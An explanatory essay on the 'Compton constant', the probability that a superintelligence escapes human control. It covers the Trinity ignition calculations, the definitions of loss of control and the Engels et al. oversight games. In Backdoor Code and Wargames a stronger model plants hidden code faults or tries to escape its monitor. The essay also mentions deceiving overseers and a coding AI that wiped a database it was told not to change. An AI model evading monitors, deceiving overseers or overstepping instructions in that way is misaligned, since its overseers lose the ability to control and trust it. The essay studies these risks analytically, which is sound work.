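# The "Compton constant" and other attempts to put a single probability on AI catastrophe

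## The first atomic bomb test and the number remembered from it

The Compton constant is the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. Such an AI is hypothetical and would be far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposed the term. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the paper, called on the companies trying to build such an AI to calculate this probability.

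They took the name from Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In the story behind the name, physicists on the project feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere, and Compton supported the test after they calculated that the chance was small enough. The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Tegmark wants AI developers to make the same kind of calculation. He said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that feeling good about the risk is not enough, and that companies "have to calculate the percentage".

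It is true that the physicists made careful calculations, but the one that survives gives a ratio of energies, not a probability. The probability now attached to Compton's name comes from a Sunday newspaper supplement published in 1959, fourteen years after the test.

### Teller's question in 1942

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, as hydrogen does in the Sun. Because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, they fuse only at enormous temperatures, such as those an atomic bomb produces. In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley with Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about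 a larger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

In 1991, Bethe told the science journalist John Horgan that Teller had come to the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Horgan printed the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into carbon and oxygen, releasing a lot of energy. The fear was that this energy would heat the neighbouring air and cause more collisions, spreading the reaction around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, also credit Teller with raising this fear at Berkeley. They add that the scientists considered a second reaction, between nitrogen and the hydrogen in atmospheric water vapour.

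Oppenheimer thought it "a terrible possibility" and took a train to see Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe placed it in 1942, during the Berkeley discussions, and his order of events makes more sense. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their mutual repulsion and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus, he had also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed with him, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. Compton kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculation or the much better one that Konopinski later made at Los Alamos.

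Bethe was speaking almost fifty years after the event, and his memory was not perfect: he guessed that Compton had given his famous interview in 1947 or 1948, when the true date was 1959. There is some reason to think he made the matter sound more trivial than it was. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, published a comment by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down both the effort and the worry that lingered in 1945. A letter that Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 supports Wellerstein a little. Teller saw not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air, but he thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. (Fermi had offered bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would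 burn. Bethe took this for a joke to relieve the tension.)

### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest account of the calculation is report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It stayed secret until 1973. The report may not follow the wartime reasoning closely, but the broad argument seems to be the same. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that energy loss would exceed energy production at any temperature "by a reasonable factor" (quoted in Nautilus).

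A nuclear fire in air can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore took air at some temperature T, worked out both rates, and divided one by the other. They called the result the safety factor:

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{energy lost per second at temperature } T}{\text{energy gained per second at temperature } T}$$

The reaction can spread only if S falls below 1 at some temperature, because air that hot will heat itself further. Otherwise, the air loses heat faster than the reaction produces it, no matter how hot the bomb makes it.

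The gain, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, N\, \langle \sigma v \rangle\, Q$$

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, Q is the energy that one reaction releases, and the half avoids counting every pair twice. The awkward term is σ, the cross section, which is the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at that temperature. Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen striking nitrogen. The three physicists had to estimate it, a point that Wiescher marks with three exclamation marks in his lecture slides on the episode.

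Wherever they lacked knowledge, they assumed the worst. For the cross section σ they used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In the more pessimistic of two calculations they kept it at 2 barns for all energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion that normally keeps nuclei apart. Experimenters who fired neutrons at nitrogen had measured a peak cross section of about an eighth of a barn. For Q the three took 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) in every reaction, again because it was the dangerous choice. They also assumed that the particles from each reaction gave up all their energy on the spot, where it would do the most to sustain the reaction. They then checked the reaction with hydrogen, since a bomb over the sea might throw up clouds of steam, and found that it could not add much to a gain they had already exaggerated.

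The energy loss in the ratio occurs through the electrons. Hot nuclei collide with electrons and pass energy to them. The electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei (physicists call it bremsstrahlung, "braking radiation"), and because air is highly transparent to this radiation, it escapes and takes the energy with it. The transfer from nuclei to electrons takes time, so the nuclei can stay hotter than the electrons, and the calculation has to track both temperatures.

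The safety factor, S, was above 1 at every temperature, but it shrinks quickly as the air gets hotter, and its minimum is "only about 1.6", according to the abstract as reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. The three authors called this the only disquieting feature of their result. Wellerstein, in his comment to Horgan, gives the same 1.6 and puts the temperature at many tens of billions of degrees, against tens of millions at the centre of the Sun. No bomb then under consideration could come near that temperature. If a bomb were big enough to heat the necessary volume of air, Compton scattering would increase the energy loss, because radiation escaping a large hot region collides with electrons and carries off some of their energy.

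None of this is a probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that, at the most dangerous temperature, the gain would have to be 60 per cent higher than the physicists assumed before the air could burn. To turn that margin into a chance of ignition, one would need to know how likely the true gain was to exceed the assumed gain by that much:

$$P(\text{ignition possible}) = P\left(\frac{\text{true gain}}{\text{assumed gain}} > 1.6\right)$$

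This leaves out errors on the loss side and assumes that something heats the air that far. The right-hand side depends on how sure a physicist is about σ and Q. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives no distribution for either and deliberately uses high values for both. The chance that the truth was another 60 per cent higher was therefore presumably very small, but it could have been one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a margin of 1.6 is compatible with both.

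"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to propagate, but allows for the distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way than the one it analyses. It ends by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations. The safety factor does not account for a flaw in the argument itself, as opposed to a wrong input. Teller seems to have taken the advice. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, he asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they improved on the method and reached essentially the same conclusion.

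### Where "three in a million" came from

The probability became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in an article for *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage at length. In her account, Compton recalled a visit from Oppenheimer and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. According to Buck, Compton would not go on with the project if calculation showed that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in one million. Calculation "proved the figures slightly less", and the project continued.

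In Buck's telling, three in a million was a limit that Compton set in advance, and the estimate fell below it. Later writers dropped this distinction, and several also changed the number. Horgan reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, and *The Guardian* repeated this version in its article on Tegmark's proposal. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, write that Compton and his colleagues estimated the probability at less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is three in a hundred thousand.

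| Version | Figure | As a probability | What it is supposed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck in 1959, as Inside Science quotes her | about three in one million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | the limit above which Compton would stop |
| Horgan and The Guardian | slightly less than one in three million | about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Compton's estimate |
| Engels and colleagues | less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | an estimate by Compton and colleagues |

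The highest of these is about 90 times the lowest. Readers who went from the newspaper article to the paper it described would have seen both. The errors look like ordinary slips, with "three in one million" turned into "one in three million" and an exponent miscopied, but that is a guess. Whether three in a million would have been a sensible limit is a separate question from whether anyone calculated a figure to compare with it.

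The evidence on that second point is thin. LA-602 contains a ratio but no probability, so nothing in it could have come out "slightly less" than three in a million. An earlier note with such a figure may have existed, but these writers cite only Buck's article as evidence of one. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus also raises doubts about how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton was also a poor witness to the technical result, if Bethe was right that he had never seen it.

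Buck's figure of three parts in a million reappeared in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might one day ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe replied in the same journal that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In a classified letter quoted by Inside Science, Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, told the US Department of Energy that neither air nor sea could sustain the reaction, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield. Dudley conceded some points and proposed new scenarios. The journal's editor then closed the exchange, observing that ordinary hydrogen fuses only in conditions like those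 inside the Sun.

One of the things Dudley had asked for was a new calculation with modern computers, and he got it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, both of Livermore, calculated what it would take for a nuclear detonation to spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They concluded that neither could happen on Earth under any circumstances. For an ocean to burn, it would need twenty times its real share of deuterium and an explosion of about 20 million megatons to set it off. Wellerstein gave the figure as 200 million in his comment to Horgan. The largest bomb ever detonated, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

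### Probability for an event that can happen only once

Bethe's reply to Dudley is correct if probability means frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, but it misses the point on another understanding of probability. Investigators can calculate how often aircraft crash by dividing the number of crashes by the hours flown. Nobody can do this for ignition of the atmosphere. If a thousand identical Earths had each held a Trinity test, either all of them would have burned or none would, because the laws of physics do not vary from trial to trial. The frequency could only be 0 or 1, and the calculations pointed to 0.

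Probability can also mean a credence, a degree of belief based on the evidence a person has. Oppenheimer could reasonably hold a credence well above zero in July 1942, when he had heard Teller's argument but did not yet have Bethe's answer. A few weeks later he knew more about how nitrogen behaves, though the behavior itself had not changed. Two people can also hold different credences at the same time without either making an error. Compton, who had seen no calculation, had more reason to worry than Bethe, who had done one. If Compton really named three in a million, he was setting a limit on a credence.

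A single outcome is a very weak check on a probability estimate. Suppose that on the eve of Trinity one physicist had put the chance of ignition at three in a million and another had put it at one in ten. The first estimate makes survival nearly certain and the second gives it a probability of 0.9, so the world's survival favours the first over the second by a ratio of only about 10 to 9. The first physicist is more believable because of the comparison of energy gained with energy lost, which was just as good the day before the test.

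The event that interests Tegmark, losing control of a superintelligence, is of this kind. *The Guardian* defines superintelligence more strictly than most writers do, as superior to human intelligence "in all aspects". Nobody has built one, so there is no record of how often such systems escape human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. If they could regain control, they could learn from the failure, try again and eventually measure a frequency, but a permanent loss would allow no second trial. Engels and colleagues assume a permanent loss when they extend their idea from one attempt at overseeing an AI to a series of attempts, where failure in any one would end human control for good. Any probability given for such an event is a credence, even when it is calculated using measured frequencies.

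The physicists at Los Alamos had a large advantage over anyone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they knew which two quantities to compare and had equations for both. They were uncertain mostly about a few numbers, and could allow for this by choosing values that overstated the danger. No one has yet found an equivalent pair of quantities for a superintelligent machine. Engels and colleagues start instead from games between existing language models, and count how often a weaker model stops a stronger one that is trying to get past it.

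## Saying which event the probability is of

To use a figure for the probability of AI catastrophe, a reader needs to know four things. The first is the event, which could be people losing control of an AI, human extinction, or the deaths of some stated number of people. The second is the condition, since the forecaster may assume that someone builds a superintelligence or may allow for the chance that nobody does. The third is whether the probability is per system, per year or per century. The fourth is which safeguards the forecaster assumes.

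Press coverage of Tegmark's proposal shows how easily these events get mixed up. PC Gamer quoted him on the Compton constant, "the probability that we will lose control over it", and also reported that similar calculations had led him to a figure of 90 per cent. That figure was the probability that a highly advanced AI could pose a threat to humanity, which is a different event because people can contain a threat without losing control.

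### The definition of the Compton constant

Engels and colleagues write the Compton constant as p_c(ASI), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Besides calling it the probability of escape from human control, they describe it as the risk of failure in one instance of nested scalable oversight. In this arrangement a trusted weak AI oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the superintelligence. Together the two statements come to

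$$p_c(\text{ASI}) = P(\text{ASI escapes in one run of the oversight chain} \mid \text{someone builds ASI})$$

The event here is escape, whether or not anyone dies afterwards. The figure is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, much as the three in a million attributed to Compton was conditional on someone setting off the bomb. It covers one run of the chain, so a company that repeats the process for its next model takes the risk again. The only safeguard in the calculation is the chain itself, with the number of links that gives the overseers their best chance. A different chain, or a larger gap in ability between the first overseer and the superintelligence, would give a different p_c, so it is not a constant like the speed of light.

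The calculation also contains a condition that the definition leaves out. In their games, Engels and colleagues instruct the stronger model to get past the weaker one, so the results can only show how often an AI escapes if it tries. Assuming that an AI has to try in order to escape,

$$P(\text{escape}) = P(\text{AI tries}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{AI tries})$$

Someone who thinks that only half of all superintelligences would try should therefore halve the figure from the games.

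There is a slip in the paper at the point where the definition meets the calculation. Engels and colleagues write that the win probability in their framework "serves as an estimate for p", the probability of escape. But the win probability, p_win, belongs to the overseers: it is the chance that every link in the chain holds. The estimate of escape is what remains:

$$p_c = 1 - p_{\text{win}}$$

When the target is 400 points above the first overseer in Elo rating (a score first used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins), oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in the best of the four games and 9.4 per cent in the worst, so the chances of escape are 48.3 and 90.6 per cent. Anyone who took the sentence literally would think that the worst game had a 9.4 per cent chance of escape and was the safest of the four. The error seems to be only in the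 wording, since the later formulas correctly treat p_c as the risk of failure.

Engels and colleagues also credit people with estimates of p_c too readily. They write that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton put it high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, that Yann LeCun considers it negligible, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Turing died in 1954, so he cannot have estimated how often nested scalable oversight fails. At most, these are opinions about whether things will end badly, and each concerns a different event and rests on different unstated assumptions. The same paragraph of the paper cites the 2023 statement in which AI leaders called for work on "the risk of extinction from AI". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that this statement does not explicitly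 refer to loss of control.

### Conditional and overall figures

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone builds a superintelligence by 2050. If someone does, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people lose control of it for good. Her conditional figure is 20 per cent. Her overall figure for losing control of a superintelligence built by 2050 is

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{loss} \mid \text{ASI}) \times P(\text{ASI}) = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

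or 6 per cent. If she also thinks that half of such losses would end in human extinction, her overall figure for extinction by this route is 3 per cent. She could honestly give a journalist any of the three numbers, depending on how the journalist put the question, without changing her mind about anything.

A company deciding whether to build a superintelligence should look at the conditional figure, since its decision would make the condition true. A government planning for 2050 has more use for the overall figure. Policies can also affect the two figures differently. If a treaty halved the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence, the engineer's overall figure would fall to 3 per cent, but her conditional figure might not change. Better oversight would lower both.

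The condition needs careful wording. "Given that someone builds a superintelligence by 2030" and "given that someone ever builds one" can call for different probabilities, because an early arrival would probably leave less time to work out how to control the machine. An engineer who believes this should give a higher conditional probability for the earlier date, even though her overall probability of catastrophe from a superintelligence built by then will be lower if she thinks such an early arrival is unlikely.

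Anyone giving a probability should also say whether it accounts for safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI companies' safety frameworks commonly require them to evaluate a model's capabilities before adding protections and to analyse the residual risk afterwards. If a superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of getting past its overseers, and a separate barrier then had an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, the residual risk would be 2 per cent. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who did not know whether a company's published figure included the barrier could misjudge the risk by a factor of five.

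### Units, repeated trials and the control half-life

Risks that look similar can differ widely when expressed in the same unit. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to 63 per cent over a century, because the chance of getting through a hundred such years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A risk of 10 per cent a century is only about 0.1 per cent a year. Risk also accumulates across systems. If five companies each build a superintelligence with an independent 10 per cent chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is 41 per cent.

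The Compton constant is a risk per trial, where a trial is one run of the oversight chain. To turn it into a risk over time, Engels and colleagues suppose that trials take place at a regular interval τ and that a failure in any of them ends human control for good. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p_c. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p_c)², and so on. A period of length t contains t/τ trials, so the probability that people still have control at the end of it is

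$$P(t) = (1 - p_c)^{t/\tau}$$

The control half-life is the time at which this probability has fallen to one half. Setting P(t) = ½ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\frac{t_{1/2}}{\tau}\,\ln(1 - p_c) = \ln\tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{2}}{\ln(1 - p_c)}\,\tau$$

When p_c is small this is close to 0.69 τ/p_c, so a risk ten times smaller gives control a half-life about ten times longer. (One version of the paper prints the first formula with a stray minus sign in the exponent and leaves out a logarithm in the second. The chance of keeping control then grows with time, and the half-life comes out negative.)

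| p_c per trial | Chance of keeping control for ten trials | Half-life at one trial a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.483, from the best of the four games | 0.001 | 1.05 years |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 6.6 years |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 69 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, the paper's version of Compton's figure | 0.9997 | about 23,000 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, the figure in Pearl Buck's article | 0.99997 | about 231,000 years |

A one-in-ten risk of losing control, taken once a year, leaves about a one-in-three chance of still having control after a decade, though the same risk may sound tolerable as a single gamble. Because p_c fixes the half-life in trials rather than in time, one trial a month would give a half-life of 6.6 months. Engels and colleagues conclude that the frequency of trials matters as well as p_c, and that wise policy may be able to reduce that frequency.

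The formula assumes that p_c is the same in every trial, which is doubtful in both directions. The risk could rise, because each new superintelligence is likely to be more capable than the last, and in the paper's own games oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap in ability grows. Or it could fall, if developers learn from each trial how to do the next one better. If p_k is the risk in the k-th trial, the chance of keeping control through n independent trials is the product

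$$P_n = (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

With a constant risk above zero, however small, this product shrinks towards zero, so people are certain to lose control eventually. With a falling risk they may not be. The chance that at least one trial fails can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, and 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ. These two facts put the product between two limits:

$$1 - (p_1 + \cdots + p_n) \;\le\; P_n \;\le\; e^{-(p_1 + \cdots + p_n)}$$

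If the risks add up to a finite total and no single trial is sure to fail, the chance of keeping control forever is above zero. When the total is 1 or more, the lower limit is uninformative for the full series of trials, but it can be applied to the later trials, once the remaining risks add up to less than 1. If the total grows without bound, the upper limit is zero, so the chance is too.

Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with every trial. The risks add up to 20 per cent, and the chance of never losing control is about 81 per cent. But the risk has to fall fast enough. If it is 0.1/k in the k-th trial (10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, and so on), the risks add up to a total that grows without limit, though very slowly. With one trial a year, the chance of still having control would drop below one half after a little over five centuries and keep falling towards zero.

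Independence is the harder assumption to defend. A p_c of 0.1 could mean that one trial in ten fails by chance. It could also mean a 90 per cent credence that this kind of oversight always works and a 10 per cent credence that it never does. Both readings give a 0.1 chance of failure on the first trial. After ten trials, the chance of still having control is 35 per cent on the first reading and 90 per cent on the second, where oversight that works once will always work.

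More generally, if the risk per trial is fixed but unknown, putting a forecaster's average credence into the formula overstates the long-run risk. But trials can also depend on each other in ways that increase the risk. For example, an AI that deceives its overseers undetected may become the trusted overseer of the next one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between the steps of oversight could compound errors or reduce them, but their games simulate one step at a time, so they cannot show which.

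### What counts as losing control

The half-life formula assumes that any loss of control is permanent, but most definitions in use are looser. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, one AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date". Under the broadest definition, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is an example.

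The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this reading. Its definition of loss of control, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives in full, covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A coding AI recently wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, so its user had failed to direct it reliably. If that counts as loss of control, the probability is 1, because it has already happened.

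Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, argue that the code's drafters cannot have meant to include this case, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. That reading seems right, but a forecaster who sees only the one-line definition would not know to exclude the case. The same difficulty arises with a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Its definition includes any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions, and the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

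Bengio's expert review, the *International AI Safety Report*, has a narrower definition, which changed between editions. In the 2025 edition, the definition is that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording makes clear that a loss of control counts even if people can reverse it at enormous cost, which the older wording left open. The half-life formula excludes such reversible losses.

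These events fit inside one another. Every permanent loss of control meets the 2026 definition, and everything that meets the 2026 definition also meets a literal reading of the EU code. For the same AI systems over the same period, a consistent forecaster must therefore have

$$P(\text{permanent loss}) \;\le\; P(\text{2026 definition}) \;\le\; P(\text{EU code, read literally})$$

The gaps between the three could be very large. ASIS International, summarising the 2026 report, notes that some experts call loss of control implausible while others find it likely enough to take seriously. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "loss of control".

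Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They call anything that costs less than about $1.4 billion a "deviation" and prefer not to count it as loss of control. That threshold is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion at which the US government's 2011 risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control is above the threshold and does great damage, but is possible, though difficult, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

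Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. If the sample is typical, most writers who describe loss of control in detail imagine something that people could eventually end. A forecaster thinking of such a scenario would be estimating the probability of a different event from the one in the half-life formula.

| Definition | People have lost control when | Does a reversible loss count? |
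|---|---|---|
| EU code, read literally | they cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way back | unclear |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | yes, if the cost is extreme |
| Stix and colleagues, bounded | the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible | yes |
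| Stix and colleagues, strict | the harm is permanent and maximal | no |
| Engels and colleagues, half-life formula | an AI escapes its overseers for good | no |

The grading improves on a single undefined term, but its two axes give every scenario the same score. Stix and colleagues could not put a separate dollar value on persistence, so they used the same estimate for both axes. As a result, the grading cannot represent a permanent loss of control that does little economic damage. They also exclude human disempowerment, a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, because its outcome is too uncertain to put a dollar value on.

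Yet a probability of permanent loss ought to include this outcome. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction and could instead leave humanity permanently marginalised. The 2024 interim report goes further, stating that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". An AI catastrophe also doesn't require a loss of control, since people could use an obedient AI to kill on a vast scale. The probability of AI catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of loss of control.

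People could also lose control without any AI escaping. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competition or trust in the systems' judgement. Tegmark's phrase "lose control over it" would cover this. The paper's definition, which refers to escape, arguably does not, and its games certainly do not, since each needs an AI that is trying to win. A passive loss would also be hard to date. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment at which it happened, and then there would be no failed trial to count in the half-life formula.

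## Estimating loss of control from games between AI models

A game has a result that researchers can record, unlike a gradual loss of control, which happens at no identifiable moment. Engels and colleagues used the results of four oversight games between language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work out how an overseer's success depends on the abilities of the two sides. They then calculated how a chain of overseers would do against an opponent stronger than any model that had played. The arithmetic holds up well, but it is harder to accept that the games resemble real oversight, or that the trends continue for hundreds of points past the last measurement.

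### Turning wins into ratings

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and its opponent Houdini. They used 14 models, ranging in strength from a small Llama model from Meta to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ran most of the games between February and April 2025. Every model played both roles in every game, with a couple of exceptions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, kept refusing to play one of the games. For each pairing, they recorded the share of games that the Guard won.

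They summarised these win rates with Elo ratings. In each game, a model has one rating as Guard, E_G, and another as Houdini, E_H. The standard Elo formula gives the probability that the Guard wins:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, each has an even chance of winning. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the odds are 10 to 1 against the Guard, which wins one game in eleven. With an 800-point gap, the odds are 100 to 1. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that made the observed results most probable, and repeated the fit on 200 random resamplings of the data to see how much the ratings varied.

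Fourteen Guards facing fourteen Houdinis produce 196 win rates, which the method reduces to 28 ratings. It assumes that a single number describes how good a model is in each role. If a Guard were unusually weak against one particular opponent, the ratings would average out that weakness.

### Skill and general ability

Next, Engels and colleagues asked how skill in a game depends on general ability. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people see answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377.

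They expected the same shape in any game. Below some level of ability, a player is hopeless and getting slightly cleverer does not help: a toddler cannot play legal chess. Above that level, skill rises with ability. At some point it stops rising, because nobody can play the game any better, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. Writing g for general ability and E for the rating in the game,

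$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope m is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. The paper calls the curve a "double ReLU", after a function common in neural networks.

To check the shape of the curve, they used a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game. Weak models often wrote programs that broke the rules. Stronger ones did steadily better, and the best found the winning strategy, after which extra ability made no difference. The results showed all three parts of the curve, though a few weaker models did not fit it.

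For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues chose which parts of the curve to keep by comparing a straight line, a line with a plateau at one end or the other, and the full curve. They used the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical score that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The calculation therefore includes a plateau only if some of the tested models have already reached it.

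### The four games

In the party game *Mafia*, five villagers, all played by the Guard model, try to identify and vote out one secret Mafia member, played by Houdini, before it eliminates too many of them. Both sides improved roughly linearly with general ability, and the villagers improved faster.

In *Debate*, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard judges which answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis were hardly any harder to judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, though noisy on one of them, and on a fourth neither side improved much.

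In *Backdoor Code*, Houdini tries to plant a hidden fault in a working program, and the Guard tries to notice it. The Guards did well, and even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability while the Guard's barely changed, so the Guard's lead shrank as both sides became more capable.

*Wargames* is a story about an AI company. Houdini plays an AI that aims to escape, the Guard plays the system monitoring it, and a third model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events over five imaginary months and then rules on whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times, and the AI often escaped. In the paper, the Guard's rating rises with ability while Houdini's stays about level. In their forum post about the work, however, Engels and colleagues say Houdini also improves, but more slowly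 than the Guard.

### How many links the chain should have

Each round of a game covers one link in the oversight chain. For a chain of n links, Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the target into n equal parts, so each Guard faces a model one part above it. Oversight has to succeed at every link, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for the individual links.

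Call the gap in general ability Δ_g, and let Δ_d be the gap in the game itself, meaning the target's rating as Houdini minus the first Guard's rating as Guard. If m_G and m_H are the slopes for the two roles, and the first Guard's rating is set at zero, the ratings in link j (counting from 0 to n − 1) are

$$G_j = \frac{j\, m_G \Delta_g}{n}, \qquad H_j = \Delta_d - m_H \Delta_g + \frac{(j+1)\, m_H \Delta_g}{n}$$

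and the chance that the whole chain holds is

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

When both slopes are 1, every link has the same difference in ratings and the product becomes a power:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The middle columns of the table cover a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability but no better at the game (Δ_g = 400, Δ_d = 0). This game favours the Guard, because a Houdini with the first Guard's general ability would be rated 400 points below it. The last column repeats the calculation for an even game (Δ_d = 400), in which a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability have equal ratings.

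| Links | Guard's lead in each link, in points | Chance that one link holds | Chance that the chain holds | Same, in an even game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 267 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

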